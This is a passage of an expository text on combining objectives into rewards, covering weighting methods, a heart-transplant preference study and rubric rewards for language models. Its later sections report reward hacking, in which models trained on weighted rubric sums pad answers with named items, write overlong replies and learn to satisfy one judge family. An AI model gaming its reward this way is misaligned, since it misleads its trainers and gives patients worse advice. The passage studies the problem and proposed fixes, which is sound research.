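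Even an accurate share would not be a reward. Li and colleagues' method predicts shares without assuming Bradley-Terry, but converting 80% into a score gap of 1.39 assumes that model's logistic curve. The share also omits how much people care. If four fifths of a population have a mild preference, the share is 80% whether the remaining fifth hardly care or care a great deal.

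## Choosing weights for several objectives

Comparing or rating whole responses gives each response one overall score, but designers who measure several objectives separately, such as the time and cost of a journey, must combine the measurements into one reward. They usually take a weighted sum, which multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results. The points in a grading rubric work the same way. A weight's effect depends on the unit and range of the numbers it multiplies, so the weight alone doesn't show how important its objective is.

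### How units and ranges change a weight

A traveller who wants a fast, cheap route gives time a weight of 0.6 and cost a weight of 0.4. Route A takes 30 minutes and costs 10, while route B takes 20 minutes and costs 18. The weighted sum of these raw numbers is 22 for A and 19.2 for B. Lower is better, so B ranks first. If time is measured in hours instead, the sums are 4.3 for A and 7.4 for B, and A ranks first.

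Rescaling removes the unit. On each objective, the worst option on offer scores 0, the best scores 1, and the others fall in between in proportion. B then wins by 0.6 to 0.4. But now suppose the traveller hears of route C, which takes 60 minutes and costs 18:

| Route | Time | Cost | Score with A and B on offer | Score with all three on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 minutes | 10 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
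| B | 20 minutes | 18 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 60 minutes | 18 | – | 0 |

Route C is slower than the other two and no cheaper than either, so nobody would take it. But adding it makes A rank first, because it widens the gap between the fastest and slowest times from 10 minutes to 40, which raises A's score on time from 0 to 0.75.

With two routes, saving 10 minutes adds 0.6 to the score and saving 8 units of cost adds 0.4, so a minute is worth 1.2 units of cost. With three routes, it takes a saving of 40 minutes to add 0.6, so a minute is worth only 0.3 units. B saves 10 minutes for an extra 8 units, which is worthwhile at the first rate but not at the second. To keep the first rate after C is added, the traveller would have to raise the weight on time to 0.86.

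Fixing the ranges in advance prevents such reversals. GDPO does the opposite, because it rescales each reward separately for every prompt.

### Swing weighting

Decision analysts use swing weighting to tie each weight to a particular range. The traveller imagines a route that is worst on every objective, taking 60 minutes and costing 18, and chooses the most valuable swing, or change from worst to best on one objective. The traveller then estimates the value of every other swing relative to that one, as *Prioritising data items for business analytics* (2020) describes. The analyst can give the most valuable swing a fixed score, such as 100 points, and then divides each score by the total so that the weights add up to 1, as in *Value of agreement in decision analysis* (2020).

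For someone who would pay 1.2 to save a minute, cutting the journey from 60 minutes to 20 is worth 48, and cutting the cost from 18 to 10 is worth 8. The swings score 100 and 17, which gives weights of 0.86 for time and 0.14 for cost. If only A and B are on offer, the same person compares a 10-minute saving worth 12 with a cost saving worth 8, and the weights become 0.6 and 0.4. The weights change because the range of journey times is now 10 minutes instead of 40, although the person still values a minute at 1.2.

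Swing weighting asks people to imagine unusual options, in which every attribute but one is in its worst state. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a study of how to manage an invasive species, argues that such options are unnatural for its problem. It uses a more general method in which the analyst can choose comparisons that match the expert's experience. The answers become linear inequalities, which leave a set of acceptable weights instead of a single one. *Prioritising data items for business analytics* asks participants to judge the swing from an average performer to a top one, rather than from the worst case.

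### The analytic hierarchy process

Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process, from the 1970s, asks people to compare the objectives directly. For each pair, the person says how many times as important one objective is as the other, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose the traveller also cares about comfort, and judges time 3 times as important as cost and 5 times as important as comfort, and cost twice as important as comfort. The analyst puts these answers in a table, with the reciprocals below the diagonal:

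| | Time | Cost | Comfort | Geometric mean of row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.65 |
| Cost | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Comfort | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

Each objective's weight is the geometric mean of its row divided by the sum of the three rows' geometric means. Saaty's calculation uses the table's principal eigenvector, which gives the same weights when there are three objectives.

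The answers are slightly inconsistent, because 3 × 2 is 6 and the traveller said 5. Saaty measured such inconsistency with a consistency ratio. If λ is the table's largest eigenvalue and n is the number of objectives, the ratio is (λ − n)/(n − 1) divided by the average of the same quantity for tables filled in at random. It is 0 for perfectly consistent answers, and Saaty recommended revising the answers if it exceeds about 0.1. The traveller's ratio is 0.003. It would be 0.32 if the traveller had called time and comfort equally important.

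The standard question in the analytic hierarchy process asks how much more important one objective is than another, but doesn't give a range for either. Nobody can say whether time is three times as important as cost without knowing how much time and how much cost are at stake. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American organ-transplant system uses the process to weight the attributes of patients waiting for an organ. The system's instructions ask participants which of two attributes, such as blood type and distance, is more important "if all else is considered equal". One participant may be thinking of 50 extra miles and another of 1,000, and the consistency ratio does not detect the difference.

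The process can also compare the options pair by pair on each objective. Belton and Gear showed in 1983 that adding a copy of an existing option can then reverse the order of the others, much as route C did.

### Insensitivity to ranges and the effect of splitting

In 1993, von Nitzsch and Weber tested whether people allow for the ranges of attributes without a reminder. They changed the ranges and asked for weights again, and people adjusted their weights much less than consistency required. Two years later, Fischer found that weights followed the ranges more closely when people had to state explicit trade-offs than when they rated importance directly. This is a reason to prefer methods in which people compare specific amounts.

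How a designer divides up the objectives can also change the weights people give them, and therefore the result. If someone splits travel time into driving time and waiting time, the weights on the two parts should add up to the old weight on travel time. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) gave people three objectives and described them with three, four, five or six attributes. People gave more total weight to objectives described in more detail, with several methods of eliciting weights.

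*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a procedure for choosing objectives. The designer lists everything they want and repeatedly asks why each item matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both save time, so they become one objective. The designer then chooses measurable variables for each objective and draws a graph of which variables cause which others. The reward doesn't need a term for a variable if it already includes all of that variable's causes, or includes variables that account for those causes in the same way. An algorithm finds the least burdensome set of variables that accounts for everything the designer wants to include.

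This prevents double counting, but a linear reward on the causes cannot reproduce an effect that depends on their combination, such as high speed in heavy traffic. The procedure also doesn't guarantee meaningful units. Shi and Knox suggest measuring a passenger's discomfort with a satisfaction score, whose weight depends on how someone chose to number the score.

### When crude weights are good enough

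For some purposes, the exact weights hardly matter. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that simple weighted sums often predict better than experts, even when the weights aren't fitted to data. He thought the skill lay in choosing the variables and knowing whether a higher value of each was better or worse. In one of his examples, the University of Oregon admissions committee's ratings of graduate students had a correlation of only 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings. An equally weighted sum of a few standardised measures, such as test scores and college grades, had a correlation of 0.48. Random weights with the correct sign gave 0.39 on average, and weights fitted by regression gave 0.38 when tested on new data.

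When variables tend to rise and fall together, almost any sensible weights rank people in nearly the same way. For example, if two standardised variables have a correlation of 0.5, a score that weights them 3 to 1 has a correlation of 0.96 with a score that weights them equally.

Optimisation removes that protection. An optimiser discards every option that is worse on all counts, and among the remaining options, doing better on one objective usually means doing worse on another. If the correlation between the two variables is −0.9, the correlation between the 3-to-1 score and the equal-weight score falls to 0.42. An optimiser also picks the single option with the highest score, so agreement between two sets of weights about typical cases matters little. Dawes could check his forecasts against what later happened to the students, but a reward designer usually has no outside result that would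 reveal a poor choice of weights.

### Cutting-plane elicitation

A designer can ask people to choose between whole outcomes instead of asking them for numbers, then infer which weights would explain their choices. Cutting-plane methods select each question to rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible.

With two objectives, only the weight w on time is unknown, since the weight on cost is 1 − w. At first, w can be anywhere between 0 and 1. A useful first question is whether the traveller prefers half of the possible saving in time or half of the possible saving in cost, because a traveller with w = 0.5 would find these equally good. If the traveller chooses the time saving, w is at least 0.5. The next question should divide the remaining range at 0.75, so the choice is between a quarter of the saving in time and three quarters of the saving in cost. If the traveller now chooses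 the cost saving, w is between 0.5 and 0.75. Ten such questions leave a range about 0.001 wide.

With more objectives, each answer cuts the space of possible weights with a flat surface (a plane in three dimensions), leaving a solid region with flat sides. The middle of this region is commonly defined as its analytic centre, the point that maximises the product of its distances to the constraints and so stays well away from all the sides. The program finds the direction in which the weights are most uncertain and constructs two outcomes that would be equally good if the centre were the true set of weights, so that the person's answer cuts the region near its middle.

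Shi and Knox's last step fits the reward's weights in this way. They cite existing proofs that the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of objectives and to the logarithm of the precision required. The outcomes can be hypothetical, so nobody has to train a system first.

### What conflict-free answers guarantee

Shi and Knox describe their method as the first in reward design whose region of possible weights is always free of conflict. Each new question divides the region left by the earlier answers, so whichever answer the person gives, some weights still fit all their answers.

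That guarantee does not protect against mistakes. Suppose the traveller's true weight on time is 0.7, but they misread the first question and choose the cost saving. This answer limits w to values below 0.5. The next questions test 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on, and the traveller truthfully chooses the time saving in all of them. After ten questions, the estimated weight is between 0.499 and 0.5. No two answers conflict, and more questions would only narrow the range around the wrong weight. Answers chosen by tossing a coin would also leave a range of weights consistent with all of them.

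If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is 36%. Conflicts between answers are evidence that something has gone wrong, but they cannot show up if the person is never asked about the same trade-off twice. Shi and Knox present no experiments and no model of errors, so their guarantee covers only a person who always answers correctly.

Zilberstein and colleagues allow for some error by keeping weights that contradict an answer by a small margin. In simulations with six objectives, they added random noise of up to 0.1 to the difference in utility between the two outcomes being compared. Their estimated weights (scaled to length 1) stayed within a distance of 0.35 of the true ones, but the target was 0.05. The error was 30% smaller than that of another method that needs about as few questions but performs worst under noise. This kind of noise changes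 an answer only when the two outcomes have similar utility, so it does not represent a participant who misreads an easy question.

### The heart-transplant study

Zilberstein and colleagues used their method to find out what people want from the system that allocates donor hearts in the United States. The current policy sorts patients into 68 tiers by medical status, blood type and distance from the donor, and ranks them by waiting time within each tier. Earlier surveys asked which patient should come first. Zilberstein and colleagues object that such questions confuse means with ends, so they asked about the results of the whole system. Participants saw two sets of yearly results, each made up of six numbers, and chose one or said they were too close to call.

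The method starts with up to 30 cutting-plane questions. If the weights are still too uncertain, a second procedure starts from millions of candidate outcomes, each represented by a vector of length 1. Among such outcomes, the one a person likes best points in the same direction as their weights, so finding the favourite also finds the weights. The person compares a small sample of candidates, and the program then eliminates every other candidate that those answers prove worse than the current favourite.

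Participants came from several academic communities. Of these, 26 finished, and another 22 gave up after an average of 8.3 questions. More than half of those who finished had doctorates, so they do not represent the public or transplant patients. The finishers answered an average of 39.8 questions, ranging from 17 to 74, and then ten more that tested the result.

The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of these test answers exactly, or 80.0% excluding answers of "too close to call". Accuracy rose to 91.2% when Zilberstein and colleagues accepted any prediction that scored the chosen outcome at most 0.1 below the other one. That margin is generous, because the current policy and the team's optimised policy differ by only 0.133 on the same scale.

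The table gives the range of each objective, the average weight with its standard deviation across participants, and the results of the two policies in simulation:

| Objective | Range | Weight (SD) | Current policy | Optimised policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per donor | 5–22 | 0.37 (0.17) | 4.53 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 50–100% | 0.28 (0.20) | 87.3% | 87.4% |
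| Transplanted within a year | 40–100% | 0.12 (0.09) | 45.4% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, patients from poor areas | 20–80% | 0.09 (0.08) | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 20–80% | 0.10 (0.16) | 58.5% | 59.5% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0–1,000 | 0.04 (0.04) | 610 | 731 |

Participants disagreed a good deal about the weights. For patients who are biologically hard to match, the standard deviation of the weights is larger than their average. Zilberstein and colleagues averaged everyone's weights, which is one of several ways to combine people's preferences.

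They describe life-years as the objective people prioritised most, but that ranking depends on the range used for each objective. A weight of 0.37 over a 17-year range makes one life-year per donor worth about 3.9 percentage points of survival on the waiting list. If the range had been 5 to 15 years, the same trade-off would have given life-years less weight than survival.

The team then trained a policy to maximise the averaged utility on records from January to March 2019 and tested it in a simulation of the following nine months. They compared this policy and the current one with an ideal allocation made with advance knowledge of which donors and patients would appear. The ideal allocation had a utility of 0.466, the current policy 0.308 and the optimised policy 0.441. Dividing each policy's utility by the ideal gives a competitive ratio of 0.66 for the current policy and 0.95 for the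 optimised one.

These ratios depend on utility's zero point, which is only a convention. Most of the scores are measured from the bottom of the ranges in the table. If they were all measured from zero, with the same exchange rates, every utility would rise by about 0.53 and the ratios would be about 0.84 and 0.97. The optimised policy closed 84% of the gap between the current policy and the ideal, and this share doesn't depend on the zero point.

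Most of that improvement was possible without the participants' weights. A policy that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life-years scored 0.430, closing 77% of the gap. About nine tenths of the optimised policy's gain over the current one comes from life-years, which a statistical model had to estimate for transplants that never happened.

The comparison is also somewhat circular, because the optimised policy scores well on the utility that the team trained it to maximise, and the current policy was not designed for that utility. Nobody asked the participants, or anyone else, whether they preferred the new policy's results.

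Zilberstein and colleagues also tested whether a weighted sum is the right form for these preferences. Language models predicted thirteen participants' test answers from their earlier answers and their written explanations of some of their choices. The best model got 79.2% right, compared with 82.3% for the weighted sum. On 130 questions, that is a difference of four answers, which is too small to rule out preferences that are not linear.

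### Learning weights from imagined trajectories

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, apply a similar idea to tasks where trying things out is slow or dangerous, such as giving insulin to a patient. One language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. Together they propose a small set of measurable features, such as the share of the population in a critical condition during a pandemic, and guess the range of each feature's total over an episode. The program makes up trajectories by drawing each feature's total at random from its range. It then picks the pair to compare whose ranking is most uncertain given the answers so far. It considers only pairs that differ in at most two features, to make the choice easier.

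The weights apply to the features in their own units, so a bad guess about a feature's range can make the questions less informative but does not change what a weight means. It would change the meaning if the program rescaled each feature to between 0 and 1.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and highway traffic, with two known reward functions for each. They measured how closely the learned reward's ranking of 500 real trajectories matched the known reward's. Asking a language model to write the reward function directly often failed, even with a very detailed description of the goal. Learning from imagined trajectories usually did better, but did slightly worse where direct prompting already worked well. It also needed no more preference labels than two methods that learned from real trajectories.

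The labels in these tests came from the known reward or from a language model that had read a description of the goal, not from people. The known reward could not be applied to imagined trajectories, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted a substitute to the same 500 trajectories they used for testing, which may have inflated the results with those labels. The main results with the known reward also used 1,000 error-free labels or 2,000 noisy ones, far more than the 40 or so answers each transplant participant gave. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can sensibly judge trajectories that may be physically impossible.

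### What fixed weights cannot express

A weighted sum trades objectives off at the same rate in every situation. If a minute is worth 1.2 on a short trip, it is also worth 1.2 when the traveller is about to miss a flight. Designers can often fix this while keeping the weights constant by transforming a measurement before weighting it, for example by scoring the probability of catching the flight instead of the number of minutes.

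Some balanced policies never get the highest weighted total, whatever the weights. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced policy always totals 4, and at least one of the others totals 5 or more. A designer who wants decent results on both objectives every time cannot get them by adjusting the weights. If only the long-run average matters, the designer doesn't need the balanced policy, because alternating between the other two averages (5, 5).

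Elicitation becomes practical if we assume that utility is a weighted sum of the objectives. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if we instead know only that two people never prefer less of anything, finding the outcome with the highest total utility can take a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

Fixed weights are least suitable for rules. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) considers an assistant asked to share a document. The urgency of the request counts in favour of sharing and the sensitivity of the document counts against it, each with a fixed weight. A logistic curve turns the weighted difference into a probability of sharing. If urgency has any weight, this probability approaches 1 as the request becomes more urgent, however sensitive the document is. If urgency has no weight, the assistant shares at most half the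 time, even when sharing is harmless.

Brennan and colleagues built an example with a sharp threshold that no fixed weights on urgency and sensitivity can reproduce. It has 144 combinations of urgency and sensitivity, each running from 0.25 to 3. People trade the two off when sensitivity is below 2 and never approve of sharing when it is higher. The best-fitting weights are 2.18 for urgency and 2.98 for sensitivity. With these weights, the assistant shares a document with a sensitivity of 2.5 in 29% of cases at an urgency of 3, and would pass 50% at 3.4 and reach 97% at 5. A policy that counted how often people had approved of each action in each situation had about one fifteenth of the error, but it needed around 139 experiences of every situation.

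A large penalty can enforce a rule if the designer knows the most an agent could gain by breaking it. When an agent always takes the option with the highest total and no task is worth more than 100, a penalty of 101 for breaking the rule is enough. If the maximum is unknown, no finite penalty is guaranteed to be large enough.

### Constraints and priority orderings

A designer can use a constraint to limit one objective and maximise another within that limit. The traveller might want the cheapest route that takes at most 25 minutes, which is B. Route A stays excluded however cheap it becomes. A limit of 25 minutes has a unit, so it is easier to discuss and check than a weight of 0.6. Training algorithms often enforce a limit with an adjustable penalty, which they raise while the policy exceeds the limit and lower when the policy is below it. This process finds the weight, so the designer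 only has to choose the limit.

The drawback is that the choice changes abruptly at the limit. The rule rejects a free route that takes 25 minutes and one second in favor of one that takes 25 minutes and costs 18. Constraints in reinforcement learning also commonly apply to averages, so a policy can break the limit on some trips and make up for it on others. If no option meets the limit, the rule selects none. Brennan and colleagues add that a hard prohibition can do harm when it is mistaken, since experience cannot correct it.

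A priority ordering, also called a lexicographic ordering, ranks the objectives and uses each one only to break ties on those above it. It can compare any two options, but no gain in a lower objective can make up for a loss in a higher one. This breaks the continuity axiom, because if safety comes first, even the smallest added risk outweighs any saving in money. When an objective is measured precisely, exact ties almost never happen, so the objectives below it rarely affect the choice.

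Treating small differences as ties lets lower-priority objectives affect the choice again, but it can produce circular preferences. Suppose the traveller puts time first and ignores differences of up to 5 minutes. Three routes take 20, 24 and 28 minutes and cost 18, 14 and 10. The 24-minute route beats the 20-minute one because it is cheaper and their times count as tied, and the 28-minute route beats the 24-minute one for the same reason. But the 20-minute route beats the 28-minute one because it is 8 minutes faster. The traveller can avoid the circle by finding the fastest route, keeping every route within 5 minutes of it and taking the cheapest of those, which here is the 24-minute route. That choice again depends on which routes are available, because without the 20-minute route the traveller would take the 28-minute one.

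## Points and weights in rubrics for language models

Many tasks for language models, such as giving medical advice, have no answer that a program can check. Trainers often reward a model on these tasks with a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. They use a second language model, the judge, to check which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the share of the available points that the response earns. This reward is a weighted sum in which each objective is either met or not. Somebody still has to choose the points, but they don't depend on a choice of unit or range, unlike the weights on time and cost in a journey.

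### From criteria to a reward

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a benchmark of 5,000 conversations about health. Clinicians wrote roughly 48,000 criteria, and each conversation has its own rubric, with 11 or 12 criteria on average. A criterion carries positive points if it describes something a good response should do and negative points if it describes a mistake. A model judges which criteria a response meets, and the points for those criteria determine the score.

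Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used this kind of scoring for training. They had a language model write a rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, with a reference answer as a guide. It labelled every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the team turned these labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. During training, the judge returned a yes or no for each criterion. The reward for response y to prompt x was

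r(x, y) = Σ wⱼcⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Avoiding a pitfall counts as meeting a criterion. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps every reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. In GRPO the division has no effect, because GRPO normalises the rewards for each prompt anyway.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The two essential criteria are using the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents. Three more criteria are important, one is optional and one is a pitfall, so the weights add up to 2 × 1.0 + 3 × 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 5.3. A response that recommends the wrong dose but meets the other six criteria scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81.

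### How much the points matter

The language model that wrote the rubrics also gave each criterion a number. In the bicarbonate rubric, these numbers are 5 for essential criteria, 3 or 4 for important ones, 2 for the optional one and −1 for the pitfall. Neither these numbers nor the weights that the team set by hand come from a measurement. A pitfall counts a fifth as much as an essential criterion under the model's numbers, and nine tenths as much under the team's weights.

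To see whether such choices affect training, Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. It scored 37.2% with the full rubrics, 38.8% without the importance labels, and 34.9% with only the essential criteria. Removing the labels leaves the criteria unchanged, so comparing the first two scores isolates errors in the points. The model benefited from the broader set of criteria but not from the labels. However, a language model had assigned the labels, so the result doesn't show that carefully chosen points would be useless.

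Expert rubrics had no clear advantage either. In a related comparison, training on the physicians' HealthBench rubrics gave a score of 34.8%, and training on rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers gave 35.9%. The score was 32.0% when the model wrote the rubrics without reference answers.

These results resemble Dawes's finding that equal weights often predict as well as fitted ones. The measure of success is a HealthBench score, which is itself a sum of points, so the results cannot show whether adding up points is a flawed method.

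### Compensation between criteria

Suppose a rubric has one vital criterion worth 10 points, such as telling a parent to take a feverish newborn to hospital, and five minor ones worth 3 points each, such as a reminder to offer fluids. A response that meets only the minor criteria earns 15 of the 25 points, a reward of 0.60, while one that meets only the vital criterion earns 0.40. Training will therefore favour the first response, even though it doesn't tell the parent to go to hospital.

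The designer could make the vital criterion worth more than 15 points. But the number needed depends on the length of the rubric, and with ten minor criteria it would be more than 30. And if the minor advice is worthless without the vital advice, no fixed number of points can express that. The fault is then in the rule for combining the verdicts, and it would remain even if the judge never made a mistake.

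Optimisation makes compensation more likely, because a weighted sum gives the same credit for meeting a criterion however hard it is to meet. Suppose the model gives the vital advice 20% of the time and could reach 30% by learning some difficult clinical reasoning. This would raise its average reward by 0.10 × 10/25 = 0.04. If it now mentions fluids 10% of the time, learning to always mention them would be easier and would raise its average reward by 0.90 × 3/25, or about 0.11, which is more than twice as much.

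### Explicit and implicit aggregation

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. They compare it with implicit aggregation, in which the judge receives the response and the whole labelled rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. This removes the need to set weights by hand, but nobody can inspect how the judge weighs the criteria. The rating also brings back the assumption that the steps of a scale are equal.

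Implicit aggregation gave the strongest results overall. Compared with a judge that rated responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric, it produced relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on a multiple-choice science test. Its advantage over a judge that saw a reference answer but no rubric was smaller. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret but potentially brittle, and leave the choice to practitioners.

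A later experiment found a much larger difference between the two methods because it measured something that the training reward did not. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) scores medical responses in two ways. Coverage is the score on the criteria specific to each HealthBench conversation, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria on which physicians had reached a consensus, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. The researchers kept this second set out of training. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with different rewards, three times each:

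| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by 28.1 points, more than half. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote a 10,900-character reply that failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Replacing the sum with one overall score recovered 10.7 of the 28.1 points.

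### Protocol-level rubrics

The last row of the table shows the method that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes to counter reward hacking, earning a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. Before training, a language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a medical protocol, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding where the patient should go. It rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, which names a condition that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. The judge returns one verdict per group. A group earns the combined weight of its criteria only if the response meets all of them and the failure clause does not apply.

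The researchers measured the incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how each edit changed the reward. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9. Paraphrasing alone changed the reward by about 1 point. Under the protocol-level rubric, naming an item raised the reward by 2.2 points and deleting the recommendation lowered it by 2.2.

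This experiment comes closest to isolating the aggregation rule. The grouped version and the version with one overall score both keep the exact wording of every criterion and the same training method. Appropriateness rose in both, but stayed about the same with new weights and shorter responses. However, giving one verdict on a group of criteria is a different task for the judge from checking them one at a time, so some of the gain could come from better verdicts rather than from the new aggregation rule.

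The remedy was also partial, since every model trained on a rubric reward scored far below the untrained model on appropriateness. A high score on one group of criteria can still offset a low score on another, and the protocol-level model's responses became more than three times as long as the untrained model's. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, reached 66.3 on appropriateness and did about as well as the protocol-level rubric on HealthBench. However, it lowered accuracy on medical exam questions by 5.7 points, compared with 0.1 for the protocol-level rubric.

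The effect of the weighted sum also varied by subject. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine and 11.2 in science but rose by 16.0 in writing, for reasons the researchers don't know. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while the full method, which also rewrites them, recovered 7.5. So in science, the wording of the criteria mattered as well as the rule for combining them.

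### Vetoes, groups and dependencies

A veto makes one criterion a condition for all the credit. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a veto to train a model that answers questions about images. If the judge confirms that a response has fallen into a pitfall, such as describing an object that isn't in the image, the response loses its credit for the final answer and the rest of the rubric.

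*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) limits the veto to one part of the score. The researchers train agents that use software tools, scoring tool choice, tool inputs, response safety and helpfulness separately. Breaking a non-negotiable criterion gives that whole part a penalty score, but the other parts can still earn credit. Programs do nearly all the checking, and a model judge decides only whether the agent refused, so a judge's misreading rarely triggers the penalty.

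Dependency models reduce credit instead of cancelling it. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, have a language model mark which criteria depend on which. If criterion i depends on criterion j, the probability that i deserves credit becomes

qᵢ = pᵢ × [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λ],

where pᵢ is the judge's score for i, qⱼ is the adjusted probability for j, and λ is the share of credit that i keeps when j fails. The team set λ by hand to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 when the second criterion applies only if the first one holds. If a criterion has several prerequisites, the bracketed factors multiply.

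Applied to the rubric with one vital criterion and five minor ones, the rules give these rewards:

| Rule | Only the minor criteria met | Only the vital criterion met |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Veto if the vital criterion fails | 0 | 0.40 |
| One group with the vital and two minor criteria, another with three minor ones | 0.36 | 0 |
| Minor criteria depend weakly on the vital one | 0.36 | 0.40 |
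| Minor criteria depend strongly on the vital one | 0.12 | 0.40 |

Grouping stops rewarding isolated criteria, but it doesn't make the vital criterion count for more than the others in its group. In this example, it still ranks the two responses in the wrong order. Putting all six criteria in one group would give both responses 0, and GRPO provides no training signal when all the rewards for a prompt are equal. In the medical experiment, using a single group gave every response the same reward in about two thirds of the sets that GRPO compared.

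Strict rules also magnify the effect of the judge's mistakes. Suppose a group of ten criteria must all be met, and the judge scores each one separately. If it recognises each met criterion 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a perfect response passes only about 60% of the time. A veto has the same weakness, because one wrong verdict can cancel all the credit for a good response.

Lv and colleagues tested how strictness affects performance by comparing three rules with the same rubrics, judge and training method. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each rule and averaged its scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks. The weighted sum scored 66.4, hard gating (which cancels all credit for a criterion whose prerequisite fails) scored 64.0, and the dependency model scored 72.6. With another model, the scores were 66.6, 64.1 and 73.9, respectively. In a blind comparison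 of 250 pairs of responses, people preferred the dependency model's response to the weighted sum's in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties.

The gain required sensible dependencies. Two annotators checked 180 of them and found 92% valid. When the team rewired the links at random, the HealthBench score fell slightly below that of the weighted sum. The wording of the criteria also explains part of the gain. Writing the prerequisites into the criteria, while still adding points as usual, raised the average across the two models from 66.5 to 70.2, more than half the way to the dependency model's 73.3.

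### How reliable model judges are

A model judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, asked GPT-5.5 for three independent verdicts on the same responses and criteria. Individual verdicts differed from the consensus only 1.27% of the time. This low rate shows that the verdicts were repeatable, but it doesn't show that they were correct.

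Different judges agree much less on overall quality. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two models that weren't shown a rubric compared responses from before and after training on a weighted sum. For medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the response from before training in 66% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did in 94%. For science, the figures were 1% and 90%, so at least one of the two must be a poor judge of scientific answers.

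Training can also increase disagreement between judges. On about a quarter of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed the untrained model's answer while DeepSeek failed it. After training on the weighted sum, that share rose to nearly half. The model had apparently learned to satisfy one family of judges in ways that another rejected, so some of the apparent aggregation error is error in the verdicts.

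Rubrics make a judge's task easier. Gunjal and colleagues paired answers that practitioners had approved with altered versions and asked judge models of several sizes to score both. Giving the judges the rubric helped all of them score the approved answer above the altered one, and the smallest judges improved most.

### Unequal gains across criteria

Some reward designers score responses by the judge's confidence instead of its yes-or-no answer. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) score a response on each criterion as the log probability that the judge answers "Yes" minus the log probability that it answers "No". They define a criterion's gain as the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't.

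The gain multiplies the weight, much as a reward's spread does in GRPO. If the gain is 20 for one criterion and 5 for another, the first counts four times as much when their weights are equal. With a small model, Mistral-7B, as the judge, the gain averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

Rescaling each criterion so that responses that fail it average 0 and responses that meet it average 1 equalises the gains, but it can make the reward less accurate. When Fan and colleagues tried this on a dataset with known correct verdicts, which let them calculate the gains exactly, the share of response sets that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. Dividing by the gain also divides the judge's errors. A typical error of 5 becomes 0.25 on a criterion with a gain of 20 and 1 on a criterion with a gain of 5, so the criterion that the judge distinguishes poorly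 now adds four times as much noise. A large gain partly reflects how well the judge can tell whether a response meets a criterion, and equalising the gains throws that information away.

Their alternative limits extreme scores. For each prompt, it divides all the judge's scores into a low and a high cluster, finds the median of each, and moves any score outside the range between these medians to the nearer one. With medians of −10 and 10, a score of 25 becomes 10 and a score of 3 stays the same.

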